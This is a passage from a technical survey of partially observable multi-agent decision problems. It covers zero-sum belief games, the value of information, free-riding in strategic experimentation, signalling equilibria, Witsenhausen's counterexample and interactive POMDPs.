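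Anyone who demands only the second kind of robustness has more options. Kandori weakens the belief-free condition so that players need a correct belief about the rival's latest signal, but not about anything earlier. If the signals are sufficiently correlated, this produces an equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers to follow the strategy, so the objection from indifference does not apply. In Kandori's example, its payoff is also higher than that of any belief-free equilibrium. Letting the players report their signals to each other can also make cooperation stable, even when the signals are independent. Heller leaves open whether cooperation can be stable when the signals are independent and the players cannot communicate. This matters for competition law because, if it cannot, firms with such signals would have to communicate to collude.

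## Rivals who share the same information

If a rival can change strategy, the hidden state cannot include a fixed rule for the rival's behavior, so the player's problem is no longer a POMDP. Much of the single-agent method still works if all information is public. Suppose the players start with the same belief and, after each step, all see the same signal and one another's actions. They then always hold the same belief about the state, and each knows that the others hold it.

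### A game at every belief

The players update this shared belief with the usual formula, using the pair of actions $(i,j)$ in place of the single action. The formula does not include their strategies, just as it does not include a lone decision maker's policy, because both players see the actions. If the actions were hidden, each player would have to infer the rival's action from the rival's strategy, and the belief would depend on what the player thought that strategy was.

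Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, sets out the resulting equation for two players with opposed interests. The first player chooses probabilities $x$ for the rows of a table and the second chooses probabilities $y$ for the columns. In the notation used for POMDPs, the first player's value is

$$V(b)=\max_{x}\min_{y}\sum_{i,j}x(i)\,y(j)\Big[\rho(b,i,j)+\gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,i,j)\,V(b^{i,j,o})\Big].$$

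At each belief, the bracket gives a payoff for every pair of actions, and $V(b)$ is the most the first player can guarantee in the game with those payoffs. Solving this small game, in which the players may need to randomise, replaces taking the maximum in the Bellman equation. Value iteration still converges, because changing every payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the value of the game by at most $\varepsilon$. Each player also has an optimal strategy that depends only on the belief.

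If the players' interests are not strictly opposed, the game at a belief may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and there is no single value function. A Markov strategy depends only on the current belief. If all players but one use Markov strategies, the remaining player faces an MDP over beliefs and has a Markov best response. Other equilibria may exist in which the players also react to how they reached the belief.

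### The smallest example

Suppose the state is L with probability $p$ and R otherwise, there is one decision, and the payoffs are

$$\text{L: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{R: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A lone agent who chooses both the row and the column would pick the top left corner, worth $p$, or the bottom right, worth $1-p$. The value is $\max(p,1-p)$, which is convex, like the value function of every POMDP.

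Now an opponent chooses the column and tries to keep the payoff low. If the row player picks the top row with probability $x$, the payoff is $xp$ against the first column and $(1-x)(1-p)$ against the second. The row player maximizes the guaranteed payoff by making these equal, which requires $x=1-p$ and gives a value of $p(1-p)$. This function is concave, so the inequality that made free information harmless for a lone decision maker is reversed, and a public signal about the state can never help the row player in this game.

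At even odds the value is 0.25. If someone publicly reveals the state, the opponent picks the second column in state L and the first in state R, and the row player gets nothing. The row player would gain if only they learned the state, as the last column of the table shows.

| Signal at even odds | Lone agent | Row player, if both see the signal | Row player, if only the row player sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
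| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right 85% of the time | 0.85 | 0.1275 | 0.425 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

(If the game is repeated, a row player who acts on private knowledge also gives it away.)

The value $p(1-p)$ is also curved everywhere, even with only one decision left. A finite list of alpha-vectors cannot represent it exactly, so the exact methods for POMDPs do not apply.

Public information does not always favour the same side. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a survey that includes the example above, gives another in which the row player's value is $-p(1-p)$. That function is convex, so public signals can only help the row player. In a third example the payoffs are

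$$\text{L: }\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{R: }\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the value is the smallest of $4p$, $4(1-p)$ and $|4p-2|$. It is 0 at even odds, 1 at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$, and 0 again when the state is certain. A public signal that is right 75% of the time therefore raises the row player's value from 0 to 1, but a perfect signal leaves it at 0.

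### Why players cannot ignore what they know

An extra signal cannot hurt a lone decision maker, who can ignore it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) points out that this argument does not carry over to games, because the opponent may act differently. In a zero-sum game, a player's own private information still cannot hurt, because the value is what the player can guarantee against every strategy of the opponent. A player with an extra signal still has all the old strategies, so the guarantee cannot fall.

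In other games, information can make everyone worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, relay an example in which two players guess whether a card is red or black. Player 1 guesses first, aloud. If the guesses match, each player gets \$2. If they differ, the player who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing.

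When neither player has seen the card, player 2 does best to name the colour player 1 did not, and each expects \$3. When both have seen it, player 1 names the true colour, because player 2 would otherwise take the \$6. Player 2 then names it too, since the other colour would pay nothing, and each gets \$2. Both would prefer that neither had looked, but once they have, player 2 has no reason to keep a promise to name the other colour.

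Seeing a rival's action can do the same harm. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) discusses two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first produces 6 and the second's best response is 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second only 9. The second firm would like to commit to producing 4 regardless, but the first firm knows that the second would earn more by producing 3 once it saw an output of 6.

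Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, found examples of almost every pattern, including information that benefits only the player who does not receive it. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identified a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. In these games, one combination of payoffs is best for all the players. This is trivially true for a single decision maker and for players who share the same reward.

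### Sharing the results of experiments

Public information can also cause problems when nobody wants to harm anyone else. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies players who can learn from one another's experiments. In one example, several health authorities decide how many patients should receive a new drug. Each authority sees the others' results but bears the cost of its own trials.

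Each of $N$ players continually divides one unit of effort between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. The model has these parts:

- $s$ is the reward per unit of time from the safe option.
- $\lambda$ is the rate at which a good risky option produces successes under full effort, and $g$ is its average reward per unit of time, with $g>s$. A bad one never pays anything.
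- $r$ is the discount rate, so a reward $t$ units of time away counts $e^{-rt}$ as much as one now. The ratio $\mu=r/\lambda$ is high if players are impatient or successes are rare.
- $p$ is the shared belief that the risky option is good.

The first success proves that the risky option is good, and everyone adopts it. Until then, the belief $p$ that it is good falls at the rate $K\lambda p(1-p)$, where $K$ is the players' total effort on the risky option.

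Someone who ignored the value of learning would stop when $gp$ fell below $s$, at a belief of $s/g$. A lone agent who takes learning into account should go on for longer. Trying the risky option for a short time $dt$ has a net cost of $(s-gp)\,dt$. With probability $\lambda p\,dt$ it produces a success, after which the agent earns $g$ instead of $s$ forever, a gain with a present value of $(g-s)/r$. If there is no success, the belief falls a little, and an agent who was about to stop will still stop. At the belief where the agent is indifferent, the cost equals the expected gain:

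$$s-gp=\frac{\lambda p\,(g-s)}{r}=\frac{p\,(g-s)}{\mu}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the lone agent's cutoff,

$$p_1^*=\frac{\mu s}{\mu(g-s)+(g-s)+\mu s}.$$

When $N$ players cooperate, a success benefits all of them, so the gain on the right-hand side is $N$ times as large. Their cutoff is

$$p_N^*=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s}.$$

With $s=1$, $g=2$ and $\mu=1$, the cutoffs are 1/2 for someone who ignores learning, 1/3 for a lone agent and 1/4 for a cooperating pair.

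### Where experimentation stops

In most Markov equilibria, two self-interested players stop experimenting when their belief falls to 1/3, even though the pair would gain by continuing until it reaches 1/4. At a belief of 0.3, for example, a player who experiments at full effort gives up a net 0.4 per unit of time and produces an expected benefit of 0.3 for each player. The pair's benefit is 0.6, but the player who experiments gives up 0.4 for a benefit of only 0.3. Each would rather let the other experiment, which economists call free-riding.

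Keller and colleagues prove that experimentation in the symmetric Markov equilibrium stops at the lone agent's cutoff, however many players there are. The same is true of every equilibrium in which each player puts full effort into one option at a time and switches only finitely often, because someone must be the last to experiment, and that player faces the lone agent's problem.

Players who stop earlier abandon good options more often. Starting from even odds, the belief that an option is good falls to 1/3, where selfish players stop, when a good option would have had a 1/2 chance of producing no success. It falls to 1/4, where a cooperating pair stops, when that chance is 1/3. Selfish players therefore abandon a good option half the time, compared with a third of the time for a cooperating pair.

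Experimentation is also slower. In the symmetric equilibrium of the example, both players put full effort into the risky option while the belief is above about 0.456, then gradually reduce their effort as the belief falls, reaching zero at 1/3. The table compares the possibilities at a belief of 0.4, where the safe option alone is worth 1.

| Arrangement | Total effort on the risky option | Payoff per unit of time |
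|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 1 | 1.025 |
| Two players, symmetric equilibrium | 0.27 | 1.027 each |
| Two players, unequal equilibrium | 1 | 1.025 for the one who experiments, 1.088 for the other |
| Two players, cooperating | 2 | 1.083 each |

In the symmetric equilibrium, the two players together experiment about a quarter as much as one player would alone, and having a partner raises a player's payoff by only 0.002. The unequal equilibrium gives a higher average payoff because someone experiments at full effort, and its free-rider earns more than under cooperation. No Markov equilibrium leaves a player worse off than a lone agent, so the loss is only relative to what the players could achieve together.

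In the unequal equilibrium, the players have to switch roles once. Both experiment above a belief of about 0.458, one experiments alone from there down to about 0.436, and the other experiments alone from there down to 1/3. One player could not do all the experimenting below 0.458, because the free-rider, who expects the higher payoff later, has more to gain from an early success and would start experimenting at a belief where the other should still be experimenting alone.

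If the players can switch infinitely often, they can get arbitrarily close to the efficient cutoff of 1/4. They take turns experimenting, and each turn lowers the belief by less than the one before, so no turn is the last. If a player skips a turn, the belief stays too high for the partner's next turn to begin, which gives each player a reason to contribute. The pair still learns too slowly, because only one player experiments at a time.

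These results depend on details of the model. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), a success is evidence, but not proof, that the option is good. A player may then continue below the cutoff at which a lone player would stop, in the hope that a success will lead the others to resume experimenting and produce more useful evidence. This incentive disappears when one success settles the question, because the others' later experiments would provide no new information. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) keep conclusive successes but give the two players different abilities to explore. They find that all Markov equilibria involve the same amount of experimentation, though at different speeds.

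Free-riding also persists when players are patient. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), each player's effort stays the same or falls as the number of players $N$ grows. When outside information is negligible, each player's effort is $I/(N-1)$ if this lies between 0 and 1, where $I$ depends only on the belief. With $I=0.5$, two players contribute a total of 1, while ten contribute only about 0.56.

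A more basic objection is that restricting everyone to Markov strategies removes threats that could make cooperation possible, even though the shared belief is enough to compute a best response to such strategies. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) lets players respond to the past, so they can punish someone who fails to experiment by moving to a worse equilibrium. This supports higher payoffs than Markov play, and the worst average equilibrium payoff equals what a player would get by acting optimally alone.

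### Very long horizons

A lone decision maker's reward over different horizons can be compared using the average per step or the discounted total multiplied by $1-\gamma$. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002) proved that in every finite POMDP the optimal values under both measures converge to the same limit as the horizon grows and $\gamma$ approaches 1. For any $\varepsilon>0$, a single strategy also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for all sufficiently long horizons and all discount factors close enough to 1.

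The proof is easiest to follow when there are no signals. Let $w$ be the highest level that the best average rewards keep returning to as the horizon grows, and take longer and longer horizons whose best averages are close to $w$. The optimal plan for each of these horizons contains a long final stretch during which the running average stays near $w$ or above it. The beliefs at which these stretches begin all lie in a bounded space, so infinitely many of them are close together. The decision maker can follow the first of the plans with nearby beliefs until its good stretch begins, then switch to the good stretch of a much longer one. The new stretch was planned for almost the same belief, so it earns almost the same average. This works for every long horizon, so the best averages cannot keep falling below $w$. With signals, the belief at which a stretch begins is random, so the proof instead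 matches the probabilities of small groups of beliefs.

A POMDP may have no strategy that is exactly optimal for all discount factors near 1. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example with two states and no signals. The process starts in a bad state, and a "try" action pays nothing but moves it to a permanent good state with probability 1/2. A "collect" action pays 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Ten tries followed by collecting forever earn an average of about 0.999, but a sufficiently patient decision maker would do better with an eleventh try. The limiting value is 1. By the theorem, such a limit exists in every finite POMDP, although no algorithm can approximate it in every case.

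Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that zero-sum games in which the players see the state also have a limiting value if they have finitely many states and actions. Jean-François Mertens conjectured that the same was true of zero-sum games with hidden states. Ziliotto disproved the conjecture with a seven-state game in which both players see every action, signal and payoff.

The game has two sides. On one side, the first player receives 1 per step and the second player decides when to leave. On the other, the first player receives 0 per step and decides when to leave. Each player therefore wants to leave the side they control, but leaving too soon is risky. When a player tries to leave, the game gets stuck forever with some probability at the payoff they were trying to escape, and otherwise moves to the other side.

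Waiting can reduce the danger. Each step of waiting produces a good or a bad public signal with equal probability. After $n$ good signals in a row, the first player can leave with a danger of only $2^{-n}$, but a single bad signal puts the danger back to 1. Getting $n$ good signals in a row takes about $2^{n+1}$ steps on average. If the danger is $z=2^{-n}$, the player's expected loss from waiting and from getting stuck is therefore roughly

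$$z+\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{z},$$

which is smallest at $z=\sqrt{2(1-\gamma)}$. More patient players should wait for a lower danger.

The second player faces the same trade-off but is handicapped by an extra hidden state on their side, which makes the danger fall only after every second good signal, by a factor of four. The second player can therefore choose a danger of 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64, but not 1/8 or 1/32.

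At some discount factors the ideal danger is available to both. Their losses are then equal, and the first player's value is close to 1/2. At others only the first player can choose it, while the second must accept twice or half the ideal danger. This raises the second player's loss from 2 to 2.5 times $\sqrt{2(1-\gamma)}$, and the first player's value is close to $2.5/(2+2.5)=5/9$. Ziliotto's formula gives these values when the game starts on the side that pays 1:

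| $1-\gamma$ | Ideal danger | Can the second player choose it? | First player's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-13}$ | 1/64 | Yes | 0.508 |
| $2^{-15}$ | 1/128 | No | 0.559 |
| $2^{-17}$ | 1/256 | Yes | 0.502 |
| $2^{-19}$ | 1/512 | No | 0.556 |

The value keeps alternating between numbers near 1/2 and numbers near 5/9 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so it has no limit. In a variant with larger gaps between the available levels of danger, the higher number can be close to 1, and the average reward over a finite horizon also has no limit as the horizon grows.

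For any fixed discount factor, the game has a value and both players have optimal strategies based on the shared belief. But unlike in a POMDP, no single number can serve as the value for all sufficiently patient players. In the proof for POMDPs, the decision maker steers the belief to a good starting point and reuses a plan from there. In Ziliotto's game, the opponent controls half of the belief's route and also adjusts when the players' patience changes.

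## Rivals with private signals

When all information was public, the players shared one belief about the state. If each player also receives signals that the others don't see, the players' beliefs differ, and a player's own belief about the state is no longer enough to choose an action.

### Where the sufficiency argument fails

The single-agent proof needed the belief to determine the probabilities of the next state and signal. With a rival, those probabilities also depend on the rival's action, which depends on what the rival has seen. Suppose a player with history $h$ takes action $a$, and the rival takes action $a'$ after history $h'$ with probability $\sigma(a'\mid h')$. The probability that the next state is $s'$ is then

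$$\sum_{s,h'}\Pr(s,h'\mid h)\sum_{a'}\sigma(a'\mid h')\,T(s,a,a',s').$$

The player needs the joint distribution of the state and the rival's history, and the belief $b(s)$ is only part of it.

A version of the tiger problem with two listeners shows the difference. Ann and Bob face the same two doors, each with the usual rewards. If either opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random one, and a creak tells Ann that Bob has opened a door. Ann's sounds are right with probability 0.85 and come from where the tiger is after both have acted. Bob opens a door as soon as one side leads by two sounds. Compare two histories that both give Ann a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left:

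- Ann has just heard a creak and a sound from the left. Bob has no evidence about the tiger's new position, so he will listen next.
- Ann heard a creak and a sound from the left, then a sound from the right, then one from the left. Bob has heard two sounds since he opened a door. They agree with probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$, and if they do, he will open a door next and the tiger will move.

With two decisions left and no discounting, Ann should listen in both cases. Her expected total is about 3.7 after the first history but about −0.5 after the second, because Bob will probably make her evidence out of date.

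Bob's rule is fixed in this example, so adding the sounds he has heard to the hidden state would turn Ann's problem back into a POMDP. But Bob has the same reason to care what Ann has heard, since she can spoil his evidence too. If he takes this into account, his action depends on his belief about her history, which includes evidence about his own. Garrido-Merchán concludes that in general no finite sufficient statistic exists.

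### A rival who knows the state

A player's belief about the state also depends on what the player thinks the rival's strategy is. Suppose the state is left or right with equal probability, and only Ann knows which. She moves left or right, and Bob guesses the state after seeing her move. Ann earns $v>0$ if her move matches the state. If Bob guesses correctly, he earns 1 and Ann loses 1.

If Bob thinks that Ann matches the state with probability $m$, whichever state it is, then after she moves left his belief that the state is left is

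$$\frac{\tfrac12 m}{\tfrac12 m+\tfrac12(1-m)}=m.$$

Bob's belief depends on what he thinks Ann's strategy is. Unlike a lone decision maker's policy, her strategy does not cancel out of the belief update, because it depends on the state, which Bob has not seen.

Let $g$ be the probability that Bob guesses that Ann's move matched. She gets $v-g$ if she matches and $-(1-g)$ if she doesn't.

Take $v<1$ first. If Ann matched more than half the time, Bob would always guess that she had matched. She would then get $v-1$ from matching and 0 from not matching, so she would stop. If she matched less than half the time, Bob would always guess the opposite of her move, and matching would give her $v$ instead of −1. In equilibrium she therefore matches exactly half the time, and Bob's belief stays at 0.5. She is willing to do this only if both options pay the same:

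$$v-g=-(1-g),\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{1+v}{2}.$$

If $v>1$, matching gives Ann at least $v-1>0$, while not matching gives her at most 0, so she always matches and her move reveals the state.

| $v$ | Ann matches | Bob's belief that she matched | Bob guesses that she matched | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.5 | 60% | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 75% | −0.25 | 0.5 |
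| 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 | 95% | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |

(For $v<1$ Ann may also favour one side, provided she does so equally in both states. Her move still tells Bob nothing.)

A mechanical sensor that is right 75% of the time would give Bob a belief of 0.75 regardless of anyone's payoffs or how he planned to use the reading. Ann's move, by contrast, gives him no evidence at $v=0.99$ and conclusive evidence at $v=1.01$.

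### Strategies and beliefs depend on each other

Game theorists call it signalling when a player's action reveals private information that matters to others. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, describe the circular dependence that results, in which players need beliefs to evaluate a strategy, but the beliefs depend on the strategies. The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs together. Each strategy must be optimal at every stage given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

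Bayes' rule does not always apply. If Bob is certain that Ann always moves left, but she moves right, applying the rule would mean dividing by zero, and the definition allows him any belief. A lone decision maker with a correct model never receives a signal of probability zero.

The circle also blocks the backward calculation that solves a POMDP. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this the backward dependence problem. They illustrate it with two partners who want to choose the same side of a coin, where the second does not see the first one's choice. If the first chooses heads with probability $p$, the second partner's best choice is worth $\max(p,1-p)$, so calculating this last step requires already knowing how the first partner plays.

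Signalling does not arise in every game. Ouyang and colleagues note that if private information does not affect anyone's payoffs after the current period, the other players have no reason to infer it. One can then calculate beliefs before strategies. Some researchers assume outright that beliefs do not depend on strategies. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) does so to approximate a game with unlimited memory by one with finite memory. The assumption does not hold in the guessing game.

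### When the belief does not determine the action

In the guessing game with $v<1$, Bob's belief is 0.5 and every guess earns him 0.5 on average, so a POMDP solver would rate all guesses as equally good. But only one probability of guessing "matched" is part of an equilibrium, and it depends on $v$ even though $v$ affects neither his belief nor his payoffs. If $v=0.5$ and he guessed by tossing a fair coin instead, Ann would always match and her payoff would rise from −0.25 to 0.

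Here Ann gains without Bob losing, but in a zero-sum game her gain would be his loss. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a zero-sum game called Coin Toss. One player sees a coin land heads or tails and can sell it or play. Selling is worth \$0.50 with heads and −\$0.50 with tails. If the informed player plays, the opponent guesses the side, and the informed player loses \$1 if the guess is right and wins \$1 if it is wrong.

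The guesser should say heads 25% of the time and tails 75% of the time. Whichever side the coin shows, the informed player then earns the same on average by playing as by selling, and averages \$0 overall. If the selling prices were swapped, the best guess would be heads 75% of the time, even though the guesser's part of the game would be unchanged. Suppose the informed player plays equally often with heads and tails, so that the guesser's belief is one half. If the guesser concludes that any guess will do and tosses a fair coin, the informed player can average \$0.25 by selling with heads and playing with tails.

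This was a practical problem for poker programs, which compute a rough strategy for the whole game and then refine it during play. The obvious way to refine it, solving the rest of the game from the belief that the rough strategy implies, can produce a strategy that an opponent can exploit. If the rough strategy for Coin Toss plays 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails, the belief in heads is 0.6 and the refined guess is always heads. The informed player can then play only with tails and earn an average of \$0.75. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls the method unsafe and reports that in practice it produces highly exploitable strategies. Brown and Sandholm's safer methods also take into account what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game. Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used these methods.

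Rock-paper-scissors has the same problem when one player moves second without seeing the other's choice. In a variant that Sokota and colleagues use, payoffs double whenever someone plays scissors. In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every reply to this mixture averages zero, so always playing rock is optimal given the second player's belief about the first player's move. But an opponent who expected rock would play paper and win every time.

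### Two rescuers with the same goal

The difficulty arises even when interests do not conflict. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers looking for a victim who is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and each must enter a door without knowing the other's signal. They share a reward of 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other door. If they split up, they incur a penalty $c$.

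A lone rescuer who follows the signal expects $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6.0$. Someone who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would also expect 6.0, because the second signal either confirms the first or cancels it. If the rescuers each follow their own signal, both are right with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split up with probability 0.32. Their expected reward is

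$$0.64\times10-0.04\times10-0.32\,c=6-0.32\,c.$$

When the penalty for splitting up is 2, the rescuers' expected reward from following their signals is 5.36, which is the best they can do. When the penalty is 20, following the signals gives −0.4, so they should ignore them and always enter the same door, for an expected reward of 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but following them is better only when the penalty is below 18.75.

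Each rescuer's best action also depends on the other's strategy. Suppose splitting up carries a penalty of 20 and a rescuer's signal points to the right, so the rescuer believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is there.

| The partner's strategy | Enter right | Enter left |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | −0.4 | −13.6 |
| Always enter left | −20 | −6 |

The rescuer should go right if the partner follows the signal, and left if the partner always goes left. It is therefore an equilibrium for both rescuers to follow their signals, and another for both to always go left. The rescuers want the same thing and know the model perfectly, but to choose a door, each needs a belief about what the partner will do as well as a belief about the victim.

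### Witsenhausen's two controllers

Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that a second decision maker can also upset the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, in which the separation principle makes the single-agent problem easy. His example has only two steps:

1. The state $x_0$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees it exactly and adds $u_1$, which gives $x_1=x_0+u_1$.
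2. The second controller sees $x_1$ plus normal noise with variance 1, and chooses $u_2$ to cancel $x_1$.

The two controllers want to minimise the expected value of

$$k^2u_1^2+(x_1-u_2)^2.$$

The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for its moves. The second has only a noisy observation, and its moves carry no penalty. A single decision maker with a full memory would do nothing in the first step and set $u_2=x_0$ in the second, which incurs no penalty. Two controllers cannot do this because the second never learns what the first observed.

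Unlike in the single-agent case, linear rules are not optimal here. For the standard values $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$, the best linear rules have an expected cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen's two-point strategy, which *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) also describes, does better. The first controller moves the state to 4 if $x_0$ is positive and to −4 if it is negative. The second controller then mistakes the sign because of noise only about three times in 100,000, so it almost always knows the state exactly and can cancel it. The moves contribute about 0.363 to the expected cost and the errors about 0.002, for a total of 0.365.

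The first controller's action changes the state and also makes it easier for the second controller to estimate. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, a lone decision maker's controls cannot reduce its uncertainty, so it has no reason to use them to make the state easier to estimate.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, were the first to prove exactly when linear rules are optimal. If $\sigma\le\tfrac12$, they are optimal for every $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if $k$ is at least a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma=5$ the threshold is about 1.98, almost ten times the standard value of $k$. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, had found numerically that linear rules perform better for some parameters and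 nonlinear ones for others.

Below the threshold, the first controller's optimal rule is nonlinear. Lu and Li proved that the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_0$ does not converge as $x_0$ grows, so no formula with finitely many polynomial pieces can describe the rule exactly. Simple rules may still come close to the optimal cost.

The result does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) studies a version with bounded noise and another in which an adversary chooses the disturbances. In both, rules that move the state to one of a set of separate points can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. The result does depend on what each controller knows. Lu and Li cite a theorem by Ho and Chu that linear rules remain optimal if the information is partially nested, which means that a controller whose signal depends on another's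 action also knows what the other knew.

### Beliefs about beliefs

If each player acts on a private belief, a player needs a belief about a rival's belief to predict what the rival will do. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, point out that Ann's belief about Bob's belief is also private and affects her actions, so Bob needs a belief about it, and Ann needs a belief about that. The chain stops only if the beliefs at some step are public, or if everyone can calculate them from the beliefs at the previous step.

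They found a class of games in which it stops at the second step. The state never changes, all players see all actions, and the players' signals are independent of one another once the state is given. Let $\xi_A(s)$ be Ann's belief about the state, and let $\pi(\xi_B\mid s)$ be the probability that Bob holds belief $\xi_B$ if the state is $s$. Everyone can calculate $\pi$ from the public actions and the equilibrium strategies. Ann's belief about Bob's belief is then

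$$\Pr(\xi_B\mid\text{Ann's history})=\sum_s\xi_A(s)\,\pi(\xi_B\mid s).$$

She learns about Bob from her signals only by learning about the state, so the public function $\pi$ and her belief about the state are enough.

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian version of these games, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos find equilibria in which each player's action is linear in a private estimate of the state. Unlike a lone controller, the players can't compute the accuracy of their estimates in advance, because that accuracy depends on their strategies and on the actions they observe.

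### Interactive POMDPs

An interactive POMDP describes the problem from one player's point of view and treats the other player as part of the hidden state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in a journal in 2005) defines an interactive state as a pair $(s,\theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $\theta$ is a model of the other player. A model can be simple, such as a finite-state controller or a player who picks every action with equal probability. A more ambitious kind, the intentional model, consists of a belief, a reward function and everything else needed to work out what a rational player would do. Players can't observe one another's models directly and can influence them only through the world.

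Ann updates her belief about the interactive state as follows:

1. For each model of Bob that she considers possible, she solves his decision problem to find his optimal action. If several are optimal, she assumes he picks each with equal probability.
2. She predicts the next state from her action and his.
3. She considers each signal Bob might receive in that state and updates the belief inside his model accordingly.
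4. She weights every result by the probability of her own signal and rescales the total to 1.

With $a$ for the pair of actions, this gives

$$b'(s',\theta')\ \propto\ \sum_{s,\theta}b(s,\theta)\sum_{a_B}\Pr(a_B\mid\theta)\,T(s,a,s')\,O_A(s',a,o_A)\sum_{o_B:\,\theta\to\theta'}O_B(s',a,o_B),$$

where the last sum covers the signals that change Bob's model from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. It is the usual Bayes filter with Bob's reasoning inside it.

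Suppose Ann and Bob both start the tiger problem at even odds, and Ann knows this. Both listen, and Ann hears the tiger on the left. She does not know what Bob heard, so her belief covers four cases:

| Tiger | Bob's belief that it is on the left | Probability before Ann's sound | Probability after Ann's sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
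| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Ann believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and with probability 0.745 that Bob thinks so too.

If Bob's model can include his beliefs about Ann's models, the nesting has no end, and no computer can carry out the update exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models up from level 0. A level-0 player solves an ordinary POMDP and treats the other player as noise. A level-1 player has a belief over the state and level-0 models, a level-2 player has a belief over the state and models up to level 1, and so on. With at most $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 when $M = 10$ and $l = 3$.

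At any finite level, much of the single-agent theory still holds. The belief over interactive states is a sufficient statistic for the player's history, the value function is piecewise linear and convex, and value iteration converges at the usual rate. These results hold because the lower levels determine the other player's behaviour in advance, much as a fixed strategy would.

### What modelling the other player gains

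Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested the framework on a two-player tiger problem in which growls are right 85% of the time and creaks 90%. Each player gets the usual rewards, and the other player affects those rewards only by making the tiger move. The paper compared a level-1 player with one who solves a POMDP and treats the other as noise that opens each door with a constant probability of 0.1. In the one-step problem, a player opens one door at beliefs below 0.10 and the other at beliefs above 0.90, so it opens each door with probability 0.1 if all beliefs are equally likely.

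With one decision left, the two players do equally well because nothing the rival does can matter any more. With two left, the level-1 player has a higher expected reward because it knows that the rival will act differently on the last step. With three left, its advantage grows because it also tracks what the rival has probably heard. After one growl from the left and no creak, it predicts that the rival will listen with probability 0.966, whereas the noise model still gives 0.8.

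A creak is especially useful to the level-1 player, although that player would still do better alone. It means that the tiger has probably moved and that the other player will now listen for two steps, so two growls from the same side are enough to justify opening the opposite door, even if the level-1 player was fairly sure at the start that the tiger was behind it.

These values are calculated on the assumption that the other player is a level-0 player. They therefore show how much a level-1 player gains from a correct model of the other player, but not how it would do against someone more sophisticated.

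Larger problems require approximation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) extends the particle filter so that each particle contains a state and a model of the other player, whose belief is also a set of particles. This takes much less computation than a grid of beliefs, but the number of particles still grows exponentially with the level of nesting. With 100 particles per belief, the second level has 10,000 particles and the third has a million. The paper's error bounds cover only one level.

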